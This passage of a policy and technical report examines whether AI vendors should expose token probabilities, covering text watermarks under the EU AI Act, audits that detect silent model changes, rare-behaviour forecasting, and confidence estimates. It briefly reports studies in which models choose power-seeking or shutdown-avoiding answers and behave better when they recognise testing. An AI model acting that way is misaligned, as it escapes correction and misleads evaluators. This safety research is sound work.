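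These results make a large loss of quality unlikely, but they don't settle the question for Claude. SynthID-Text has an optional mode that distorts the probabilities to strengthen the watermark, and outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's settings. Nemecek and colleagues want vendors to release matched outputs with and without the watermark.

### How much can a watermark trace?

OpenAI has published detection rates for its watermark, textGrain, with a target of wrongly flagging no more than 1% of unmarked passages. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words reduced the detection rate to 17%.

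A flag alone would be poor evidence for punishing a student. Suppose a university checks 1,000 passages, 100 of them written by a model. At 80% detection, the tool correctly flags 80 passages and wrongly flags about nine of the other 900, so roughly one flag in ten is wrong. If students edit the model-written passages enough to reduce detection to 17%, the tool correctly flags only 17 and still wrongly flags about nine, so about a third of the flags are wrong.

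TextGrain gives up some detectability to keep replies varied. OpenAI sets an entropy budget, which limits how much of the model's uncertainty the key can remove. With a budget of 50%, for example, the key could tilt an even choice between two words to about 89% and 11%, but no further. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, prove that textGrain's basic version is harder to detect than Aaronson's scheme in long, heavily edited texts. For a text of 10,000 tokens where the model's first choice usually has a probability of 90%, their result implies, ignoring constant factors, that Aaronson's mark is detectable if about 3% of the marked tokens survive, while textGrain needs about 10%.

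*TextSeal2*, which presents a rival watermark, finds that textGrain detects more marked text than the other methods when all are compared at equal levels of variety. But it reports that textGrain slows generation and interferes with speculative decoding, a common speed-up in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check.

Even a correctly detected watermark doesn't identify a person. Anthropic says its mark contains no information about the user, and OpenAI's detector reports only whether it found an OpenAI watermark. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a vendor could give each customer a different key and use the matching key to identify the customer, without adding anything to the text. No outside test could reveal that a vendor was doing this. If Anthropic's and OpenAI's descriptions are accurate, their watermarks can help show that a propaganda campaign used a particular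 vendor's model, but not who ran the campaign.

A mark doesn't prove authorship. If someone writes an essay in French and has Claude translate it, Claude chooses every English word, so the translation carries the mark. A complete rewrite, meanwhile, removes the mark from text Claude wrote. Each detector can also detect only marks made with its own vendor's key, and Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict who can use their detectors.

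### What EU law requires

In late 2025, watermarking text was still unusual. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies, found that Google did it but Anthropic did not. OpenAI had developed a method but held it back because people could tamper with the mark and because it might stigmatise non-native English speakers, who may rely more on AI to write.

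Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act now requires companies that provide generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, with a transition period until 2 December for systems already on the market. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they introduced text watermarks to comply.

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, explains how companies can meet the requirement. Under the code, the marking should be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible". The code adds no duties to those in the Act, but signing it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. About 190 organisations had signed by August, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

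*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says signatories should combine digitally signed metadata with invisible watermarks. Metadata works for files but is lost when someone copies a paragraph into an email, while a watermark in the choice of words stays with the text. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) sorts the available methods into five groups, one of which is watermarking.

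Article 50(2) requires robust marking but does not mention sampling settings. Vendors could reasonably argue that they should fix these settings, because a developer who can choose the temperature can weaken the mark. That argument depends on how much the settings affect the mark.

### Can developers still adjust the sampler?

Low temperatures weaken a watermark because they leave less randomness for the key to control. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.988 and 0.012. In Aaronson's scheme, this would raise the length needed for detection from about 110 tokens to about 5,600. At temperature 0, the model always selects the most likely token, so the text carries no watermark.

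Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that text from its older models (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5) may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes temperature, top-p or top-k. Claude's temperature runs from 0 to 1, with 1 as the default, so almost any change a developer makes will narrow the choice of tokens. But a small change, such as a temperature of 0.95, should barely affect the watermark. Anthropic doesn't say how far a developer can move from the defaults before detection becomes less reliable, or whether it still applies the watermark at non-default settings.

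Anthropic removed the sampling settings from Opus 4.7 in April 2026, announced its watermark in August, and added the watermark to Opus 4.7 only in November. It has not said that the removal and the watermark were connected. Fixed settings do make the watermark more dependable, whatever Anthropic's reason for them.

Google's design shows how a vendor can watermark text and still let developers control sampling. Google describes SynthID-Text as a step after top-k and top-p. The developer's settings determine which tokens remain, and the watermarking key then influences the choice among them. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a forum thread about Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite, a reply that first said no was later corrected to say that API text does carry the watermark. Both models predate the ones that ignore sampling settings. Google therefore seems to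 have watermarked text while developers could still adjust the sampler, although a very low temperature would have left a faint watermark or none.

OpenAI lets API developers anywhere turn on a text watermark for certain models, but it is off by default. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, are to mark eligible text for users in the EU. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". Rijo notes that OpenAI hasn't named the API models that support the watermark, so it is unclear whether they include any that accept a temperature. Watermarking is a poor explanation for OpenAI's sampling restrictions, which began with o1-preview in 2024 and apply even when the watermark is off. Anthropic says it has no durable way to limit its mark to one region, so it marks text worldwide and doesn't let developers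 opt out.

A vendor can return the top few logprobs without interfering with a watermark, since it still picks each token. Sending every logit and letting the developer pick the tokens interferes with the watermark, because the developer's sampler doesn't use the vendor's watermarking key. The same happens when a developer downloads the weights and runs an ordinary sampler. To watermark open-weight models despite this, Christ, Gunn and colleagues proposed in 2024 putting the watermark in the model's parameters, so that a detector can find it from the output alone.

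Vendor control also stops customers from adding most kinds of watermark themselves. A newspaper might want to watermark its chatbot's replies with its own key, but most methods need the logits at every step, according to *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (2024). Supplying them would expose the model to the kind of extraction that Carlini and colleagues demonstrated. *PostMark* (2024) describes a method that needs only the finished text. It chooses words that suit the text's meaning, has a language model work them in, and later checks how many are present. The newspaper could do this through any API, but it would have to pay for a second pass over every reply and accept changes to the wording.

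## Do outside auditors and safety researchers need token probabilities?

Auditors, academics and government testers check whether models are safe and whether they stay the same after testing. They can do much of this with text alone, but token probabilities would make some of it far less work, especially measuring how often a model does something very rare. Testers would mostly need probabilities for text they supply, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer on their current models. An EU code for the most advanced models mentions giving logits to outside evaluators, but vendors can still argue about when that is necessary.

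### Detecting silent changes

An audit applies only to the model the auditor tested, and a vendor can change a model without changing its name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of the Grok model with altered hidden instructions. The paper proposes a cheap way for outsiders to notice such changes.

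The auditor sends the prompt "x", asks for a single token in reply, and records the logprobs of the most likely tokens. The prompt hardly matters, because most changes to a model alter nearly all of its parameters and so shift its probabilities everywhere. Logprobs also vary slightly between identical requests, as server load affects the rounding, so the auditor repeats the request and compares averages. With $\bar a_i$ for token $i$'s average logprob in the earlier requests, $\bar b_i$ for its average in the later ones, and $n$ tokens in total, the test calculates

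$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i-\bar b_i\right|.$$

A program then shuffles all the requests into two random groups, recalculates $S$, and repeats this many times to see how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one. Suppose an auditor has ten requests from Monday and ten from Friday, and the two days' logprobs don't overlap for any token. There are 184,756 ways to split 20 requests into two groups of ten, and only the real split and the same split with the groups swapped give a gap that large, so the model has almost certainly changed.

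Chauvin and colleagues tried the test on five small open-weight models and 58 altered copies of each, which they made by training the model a little more, deleting some parameters or adding noise. The table compares the test with two methods that use only text. AUROC is the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one. The costs are for a year of hourly sampling at GPT-4.1's prices.

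| Method | AUROC | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Logprobs of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Wording of replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The logprob test could detect a single step of fine-tuning, meaning one small adjustment to the parameters after one training example. Both it and the other methods did poorly at detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. In the one model measured, a LoRA step changed the parameters about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

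The researchers then ran the test hourly on 189 model services from ten companies for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, and none in the 19 OpenAI services. They counted a change only if the score was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, so noise is unlikely to explain them. But the test can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. The researchers mention contacting four of the companies, of which two did not reply and two would not give details.

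A vendor could also cheat by recognising the prompt "x" and returning stored logprobs. Auditors could counter this by varying their prompts, which would cost somewhat more. A more basic limit is that only 23% of the services auditors could reach through OpenRouter returned logprobs.

### Detecting changes from text

Some of the same researchers have since done nearly as well without logprobs. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts where the two most likely tokens are almost tied. At temperature 0, rounding differences make the API sometimes return one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model usually makes one token clearly more likely, so the API returns it every time.

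Sending five such prompts three times each gave an AUROC of 0.9 on a similar set of altered models. Doing this every hour would cost $2.20 a year, about 16 times the $0.14 for the logprob method. That ratio overstates the difference, because the $0.14 covers one request an hour, while the researchers' main experiments used ten requests from each version of the model. A full test therefore takes ten new requests with logprobs and 15 without them.

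The text method is also better confirmed on real services. It flagged eight changes in 23 days of monitoring 53 services. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

However, the method works best at temperature 0 and requires access to the first token the model generates, which hidden reasoning prevents. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.6 Flash offer neither logprobs nor a working temperature setting. Auditors could manage with either one, so withholding both does more damage than withholding logprobs alone.

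In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse and went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. Outsiders might have caught the problem with this method, because Claude still accepted a temperature of 0 then. They could not use it on Claude Opus 4.7, which no longer accepts that setting.

### Measuring rare behaviour

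If a model does something harmful once in a million calls, ten million calls will produce about ten cases. A tester who samples a million replies can expect to see one case, but has a 37% chance of seeing none. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester needs three million replies, and a person or another model has to check them all.

An auditor can measure the probability of a specific harmful reply in one request by scoring that reply. If the logprobs of its tokens add up to −13.8, the reply has a probability of about one in a million.

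The probability of one wording is only a lower bound on the probability that a model will say the same thing in any words. Suppose a shop wants to know how often its chatbot wrongly promises a refund. "We will refund you in full" might have a probability of one in a million, and "You'll get all your money back" three in a million. The chance of a false promise is then at least four in a million, but hundreds of other wordings could make it much higher, so low scores are only weak reassurance. A high score for even one wording is a clear warning.

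The score can also be too high. Anthropic's sampler discards the least likely tokens at each step, so a reply that needs one of them will never appear, whatever its raw score. For reasoning models, a tester would have to sample many chains of reasoning and score the reply after each one, which brings back much of the sampling that scoring was meant to avoid.

### Forecasting from small tests

Even a good measurement of 1,000 prompts may miss the one prompt in 100,000 that reliably gets a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to use the worst prompts in a small test to predict how bad that rare prompt will be. The team, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested Claude models.

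A pass-or-fail test gives them nothing to work with if every prompt fails to get a harmful reply. But some prompts fail with a probability of one in a billion and others with one in a thousand, and the highest probabilities follow a pattern. With $p_n$ for the probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, the pattern is roughly a straight line:

$$-\ln(-\ln p_n)=c+d\ln n$$

The researchers fit $c$ and $d$ to the ten riskiest prompts in the small test, then extend the line. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts gets a harmful reply once in 1,000,000 tries, and the worst of 1,000 prompts gets one in every 100,000 tries. The line then predicts a harmful reply about once in 15,000 tries for the worst of 10,000 prompts, and about once in 3,000 tries for the worst of 100,000.

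To check such forecasts, they had a Claude model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances, all asking for instructions, and measured the probability of one fixed harmful reply to each prompt. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

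They also tested whether some system instructions would lead a model to choose answers that gave it more power or kept it from being shut down. On these multiple-choice questions, the forecast of the highest probability was off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where nothing in the small test had pushed the probability above 50%. That was only a little better than the simpler method's average error of 18 points.

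To deal with the wording problem, Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku by sampling replies and counting those that contained a key word. The forecasts still worked fairly well, correctly predicting 75% of the time whether the worst prompt's probability would exceed 50%. But the experiment required 100 to 500 replies for each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million in total, whereas scoring would have taken 10,000 requests.

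The forecasts assume that real users write the same kinds of prompts as those in the test, but attackers may write different ones. The largest deployment in the experiments had 500,000 prompts, far fewer than the billions of requests a popular model receives. Independent researchers would be well placed to study these weaknesses, but Claude's API doesn't return logprobs, so they can't repeat the version of the experiment that uses them, which takes less compute, on the models it was designed for.

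### Progress that pass-or-fail scores hide

A model can get steadily better at a task for years while still failing it every time. Suppose a dangerous task requires ten correct tokens in a row, and a tester tries it 100 times with each new model:

| Probability of each correct token | Chance that all ten are correct | Expected passes in 100 tries | Average logprob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0006% | 0 | −1.20 |
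| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.1 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 3 | −0.36 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 35 | −0.11 |

Someone who counts passes sees almost no progress across the first three models and then a sudden jump. The average logprob rises throughout, which gives a vendor or regulator time to prepare. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work on how tests that use only prompts and replies can mislead people about abilities that seem to emerge suddenly.

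Charnock and colleagues point out that probabilities also make ordinary tests more precise. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 200 multiple-choice questions correctly. Sampling one answer per question adds a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points to its score, while reading the probability of each correct option adds none. Asking every question ten times would reduce the error to 1.1 points, at ten times the cost.

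Some tests need the probabilities of sentences the model may not write itself. For example, to test whether a model knows that a camper could make a pillow by stuffing a sweater with leaves but not with water, researchers compare the probabilities of "leaves" and "water" at the end of a sentence about the camper. Seeing only the model's top choice, which might be "clothes", wouldn't answer the question. Researchers test grammar in the same way, by comparing the probabilities of a correct sentence and a slightly altered one. Asking the model which sentence is correct is a different test, and favours models with more post-training. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) describe both tests and say they know of no closed model since GPT-3 and its contemporary Jurassic-1 that has let researchers choose which tokens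 to score.

The case for smooth scores is weaker for the abilities that worry safety researchers most. An AI agent can break into a computer network in thousands of ways, so there is no single correct text to score. Testers can divide the task into stages and count how many the agent completes, which measures partial progress from text alone. For short answers, hidden reasoning tends to push the final probability close to 0 or 1, so the score becomes close to pass or fail.

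### What researchers have asked for

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published research and interviewed AI researchers to find the minimum access that different kinds of work need. They recommend a research API, at least for trusted researchers on relevant projects, that provides logits, a choice of sampling algorithms, fine-tuning and stable model versions. But they found that ordinary sampling was enough for many evaluations at the time, so their case for logits depends more on future evaluations and other kinds of research.

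Casper and colleagues want auditors to have much more than logits, mainly access to the model's internals, the ability to fine-tune it, and documents about how the vendor built it. An auditor who sees only prompts and replies has trouble finding unusual failures and can't tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. In their table of auditing techniques, probabilities alone make only one new technique possible, an automated search for prompts that break the model's safeguards.

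According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), one advantage of text-only access is that auditors test the system as it behaves in practice, including the vendor's sampler and filters, whereas logprobs describe only the model. The paper treats this access as the minimum an audit needs, which doesn't rule out asking for logprobs as well.

*AI labs can boost external safety research* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) lists logprobs among the things vendors could share with safety researchers, alongside early access, fine-tuning and versions of models trained only to be helpful. By 2026 much of the argument had moved to whether outsiders could use the strongest models at all, because vendors were keeping them to themselves for longer or releasing them with safeguards that also blocked legitimate research. Logprobs matter little to researchers who can't use the model, so those who have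 to choose what to ask for may reasonably put early access first.

### What the EU code requires

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) says that evaluation teams should have adequate access to a model, including its logits and details of its internal workings "as appropriate". This applies to independent external evaluators as well as the vendor's own staff. The code is separate from the EU's code on marking AI-generated text, and its safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission.

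The words "as appropriate" weaken this considerably. The code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing serious risks, so a vendor could argue that an evaluator doesn't need logits for a particular test. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes the list as examples of adequate access. A vendor can also skip external evaluation if the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or if the vendor searches for qualified evaluators and finds none.

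Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to make the standard more precise. The middle level, which they suggest for models with significant jumps in capability, includes logprobs. The lowest level, text-only access, might be enough for a minor update. If regulators adopted this reading, vendors would struggle to justify withholding logprobs from the evaluators of a major new model.

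Under the code, after a model's release, vendors should give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to its most capable version, its chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The list omits logits, which matters because the test for silent changes would be most useful in continued monitoring.

The code is voluntary, and companies can show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand access to a model itself.

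### Is vetted access enough?

Vendors could give logprobs to approved evaluators and withhold them from everyone else. This should be enough for measuring rare behaviour and scoring capability tests, since a few evaluators can do that work. A vendor can hold them to contracts, log their requests and close their accounts afterwards. Evaluators could still work out details such as the model's width, but Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and think safeguards common in other industries could manage the risk.

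Vetted access works less well for detecting silent changes. If evaluators have their own private connection, a vendor could change the model customers use without changing the one evaluators test. So the test has to run on the public service, preferably from accounts the vendor can't identify. It needs the logprobs of only one token an hour, which would be of little use to a competitor trying to copy the model.

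Vetted access also helps only if vendors grant it, and there is little public evidence that they grant it for logprobs. In January 2024 Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading closed model that had gone beyond prompts, replies and limited documentation. Later that year Stein-Perlman listed what each vendor had given outside researchers. The list includes no vendor giving special access to logprobs, though OpenAI had shared GPT-4 with a few researchers before release and let some fine-tune it.

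Two years later, Charnock and colleagues still described access as limited and inconsistent. Evaluators often saw only the model's replies, sometimes with its chain of thought. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. When evaluators have so little time, being able to score text in a single request would be especially valuable.

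Models can also recognise when someone is testing them, which Apollo Research (2026) describes as a challenge for evaluations. Logprobs don't solve this problem, because if a model behaves better when tested, a harmful reply will get a lower probability in the test than in real use.

The EU code may eventually produce better evidence. Vendors must send the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, a report that describes the access they gave external evaluators. Either the vendor or the evaluators can write that description. The AI Office could therefore learn which evaluators received logits, though the public may not.

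## What arrangements lie between full logits and a fixed interface?

A developer who can't get token probabilities can prompt the model for a confidence estimate, or run the same request many times and count how often each answer appears. Vendors could return rounded logprobs, or probabilities for a few labels the developer names, instead of every logit. For tools that classify cases, label probabilities would probably be the best compromise, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer them on their strongest models.

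### Asking for a percentage

The cheapest substitute for token probabilities is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage with its answer. This takes one call and works through any API, so it is a common choice for agents built on closed models, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026).

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurate these percentages are by giving 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions were practically unanswerable, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day. The study used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing among the four options and stating 25% each time would score about 0.19.

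| | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

A model that was right 76% of the time and always stated 76% would score 0.182. Opus 4.6 did much better, so its percentages must help separate right answers from wrong ones. Some of that improvement may come from spotting the unanswerable questions, which is easier than doubting a wrong answer to an ordinary one.

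Results on office work are more mixed. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) had models answer questions from a folder of invented finance and insurance documents. When the folder held only relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of at least 90%. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 83% of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5 was much better calibrated. Among its answers with at least 90% confidence, the average confidence was 94.5% and 95% were right, though accuracy fell to 89% when the folder also held irrelevant documents. The test had only 41 questions, and its grader marked some correct answers wrong, so the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence and accuracy is probably smaller than measured. But on this task, a confidence cut-off below 90% would not have flagged any of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers.

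Agents that operate a computer are a harder case. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) tested how well stated confidence separated right actions from wrong ones. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had an average AUROC of 0.684, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Small open-weight models do even worse. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), such models stated confidence 60 to 78 points above their accuracy on hard ten-option questions, and some replies contained no readable number. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found stated confidence and token probabilities about equally well calibrated in English, but in African languages stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.561, compared with 0.429 for token probabilities. A company that relies on stated confidence should therefore check it separately in each language its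 customers use.

Models also tend to repeat a few numbers when giving their confidence. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) found that Qwen3-32B used only eight different percentages on a set of film reviews, and gave exactly 95% more than half the time. With the least confident 23.6% of reviews set aside, 97.9% of the rest were classified correctly. The next possible cut-off set aside 39.7% and reached 98.7%. A developer who needed 98% would have to set aside another 16.1% of the reviews, even though the first cut-off was only 0.1 percentage points short.

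A model's stated confidence sometimes ranks answers better than its logprobs do. Across four datasets, Merdjanovska and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.661 from Qwen3-32B's stated confidence and 0.623 from the probability of its label. Kumaran found the opposite with four other models, so a developer who has access to both measures should compare them on past cases.

Better prompts somewhat improve the calibration of a model's stated confidence. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, asked four models for several candidate answers with probabilities that added up to 1. This still took a single call, and the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.141, compared with 0.235 when they asked for one answer and one percentage.

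Vendors could also train models to state better percentages, which would reveal nothing about their logits. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states $q$, the average Brier penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2,$$

which is lowest when $q=p$. Training with this penalty therefore favours honest percentages. The difficulty, according to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), is that reinforcement learning can reward only the percentages a model tries. A model that nearly always states 95% will seldom try 60%. The paper's remedy is to train the model on example percentages first, so that it starts with a wider range.

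### Running the request many times

If an answer's true rate is $p$ and a developer counts how often it comes up in $n$ calls, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a rate of 20%, the numerator is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A standard error of 2 percentage points requires 0.16/n to equal 0.02², or 0.0004, so n is 400 calls. About a third of estimates will still be off by more than 2 points. Halving the standard error to 1 point would take 1,600 calls.

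The 400 requests cost less than they might seem to, because vendors discount input they have recently processed. Anthropic charges $2 per million input tokens for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but 10 cents per million for repeated input. Sending a 10,000-token insurance claim 400 times would cost $8 at full price and about 42 cents with the discount. The developer still pays full price for the output, including any reasoning.

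Very small samples give a poor ranking. Merdjanovska and colleagues took four answers per case and counted agreement, which produced an AUROC of 0.573 at four times the cost of a plain label. Asking once for the two most likely labels, with a percentage for each, produced an AUROC of 0.689 at 2.3 times the cost of a plain label.

Combining the two methods works better. In Wang and Zhang's tests, averaging stated percentages over five samples raised the average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.81 and lowered the ECE from 0.235 to 0.121. But on an easy set of questions that GPT-5-mini got right about 95% of the time, its ECE rose from 0.010 to 0.108, presumably because averaging lowered its confidence in correct answers.

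### Returning fewer or rougher logprobs

Where OpenAI still returns logprobs, it returns at most 20 per token. That is enough for a threshold on a yes-or-no label, or for averaging a grade from 1 to 9. It also allows a fix for the shortage of distinct percentages. Merdjanovska and colleagues average over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\text{confidence}=\sum_{d=0}^{9}10d\,P(\text{tens}=d)+\sum_{d=0}^{9}d\,P(\text{units}=d)$$

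For example, a model might write "95" when the probabilities were 0.6 for 9, 0.3 for 8 and 0.1 for 7 in the tens digit, and 0.7 for 5 and 0.3 for 0 in the units digit. The probability-weighted average is 85 + 3.5 = 88.5. On the film reviews, using this average let the researchers reach 98% accuracy by setting aside 28.1% of cases instead of 39.7%. The formula assumes that each digit is a separate token, so a model that treats "95" as one token would need a modified formula.

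A cap of 20 token probabilities is too low for some tools with many categories and for scoring most supplied text. Zhang and colleagues found that the capped output still reveals a model's number format.

How much detail rounding hides depends on the method. If a vendor rounds probabilities to whole percentages, a 10% threshold for flagging fraud still works except for cases between 9.5% and 10.5%, but a 0.1% threshold fails because 0.1% and 0.4% both round to zero. Rounding logprobs to one decimal place changes a probability by at most about 5% of its value, so 0.1% and 0.4% stay distinct. An auditor who added up the rounded logprobs of a 100-token reply would typically get the reply's probability wrong by a factor of only 1.3, because errors in opposite directions mostly cancel.

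Rounding is a weak defence against copying, though, because a student model learns nearly as much from a probability of 0.7 as from 0.67. Light rounding can also leave the number format detectable. BF16 logits between 16 and 32 are multiples of 0.125, and this pattern would still show in logprobs rounded to two decimal places.

*Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding random noise to the scores that a vendor returns to suspected copiers, as an alternative to banning them. If the noise changes with every request, a copier can repeat a prompt and average the results, but cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 requests. If the server derives the noise from the prompt, repeating the prompt gives the same wrong scores, and the copier has to find other prompts with almost the same logits. This protects the scores for one prompt, but a student model learns from many prompts at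 once, and *Caliber* does not prove a minimum amount of work for copying a model this way. In its experiments, students trained on noisier scores generally did worse.

Noise would harm an honest customer whom the vendor suspected by mistake. With a standard deviation of 0.5 on each of two logits, a payment with a 10% chance of fraud would typically be reported as having a 5% to 18% chance. Stronger noise also changes the answers. The mildest setting that *Caliber* reports for language models is meant to reduce accuracy to 90% of its normal level. An auditor looking for silent changes would be less affected if the noise stayed fixed for each prompt, because it would be the same before and after a change.

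Vendors can also refuse requests that combine logprobs with logit bias, which makes copying a model's last layer about ten times as expensive. Most developers would lose little, since they could still read a label's probability in one request and ban a word in another. But they could no longer use a bias to bring an unlisted label into the top 20.

### Probabilities for named labels

Many decision rules need probabilities for only a few labels. A vendor could accept a list of labels, such as "pay" and "investigate", and return a probability for each. Google has offered a similar interface that scored up to four candidate tokens, and OpenAI's moderation model returns scores for 13 fixed categories. For current general-purpose models, such a service has only been proposed.

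Developers with access to logprobs can build a label service themselves, but it is easy to get wrong. In the forum thread *How do logprobs work for chat completion API (for GPT-4.1)*, a developer read the answer's probability from a fixed position in the model's JSON output. Changing the spacing and punctuation in the instructions moved the answer one token later and made the model more confident about how to classify ambiguous fruits. A label service would find the right position automatically, but the wording of the instructions could still affect the probability.

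The service should report the labels' total probability. For example, a model might give "pay" a probability of 0.006 and "investigate" 0.004, with nearly all the rest on "I", the start of "I can't tell from this claim". Rescaling the two labels to add up to 1 would give 60% and 40%, which looks like a mild preference for paying. If the developer could also see that the total was only 1%, they would know that the model was very likely to output something else.

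A copier could rebuild the full distribution by naming different tokens in each request. To measure a width of 4,096, they would need probabilities for about 4,100 tokens on each of about 4,100 prompts. At 20 named tokens per request, that would take about 840,000 requests. Rounding the probabilities to whole percentages would block this, because nearly all of them would become zero. Callers could still use a threshold of 10% or 20%. A competitor could train its own classifier on the rounded scores but would learn little about how the model writes or reasons.

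Hidden reasoning is a bigger obstacle than the risk of copying, because the service would have to run several reasoning chains, average their results and charge for all of them.

### Fixed formats and developer code

OpenAI supports structured output, which makes a response follow a given schema, across the GPT-6 family. Anthropic's strict tool use does the same for Claude's calls to outside programs. Neither feature returns a probability, but a schema can require the model to state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, so that a program can read it.

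A schema can also hide a model's uncertainty. If a model gives "refer" a probability of 0.7, "pay" 0.2 and "reject" 0.1, but the schema allows only "pay" and "reject", the server blocks "refer" and the model returns "pay" two times in three. A claims tool should therefore always have a label for cases that a person needs to review.

The O'Reilly essay recommends formats beyond JSON. It notes that regular expressions, a common way to describe text patterns, can't describe nested structures, and that open-source tools such as Guidance and Outlines can, but are more complex. Such formats leak very little information. A caller could exclude the model's first choice to discover its second, but this reveals only the order of a few tokens, not their probabilities.

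A vendor could go further and run the developer's own code beside the model. In 2024, Microsoft published a prototype for open-weight models called the AI Controller Interface. The developer uploads a small program, which the server runs in a sandbox on its CPU while the GPU computes the next token. At each step, the program can restrict which tokens the sampler may choose, so the developer can apply custom rules without a network delay at every token.

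If a vendor also let the program read the probabilities, a developer could run Plugin or apply a cost threshold on the server. But the program could then write the logits into its reply. The vendor could limit the output to a fixed choice, such as "pay" or "review", though even this would slowly leak the probabilities. Twenty yes-or-no answers, each halving the possible range, would determine a probability to within about one in a million. The vendor would have to secure the environment, limit each program's running time and watch for this kind of probing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't appear to offer such a service on their closed models.

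### Different access for different models and customers

OpenAI already varies access by model. It withholds logprobs on GPT-6 Astra but allows them on lesser models, such as GPT-6 Luna, when reasoning is off. This protects the most valuable models while still serving high-volume sorting, the kind of work OpenAI recommends Luna for.

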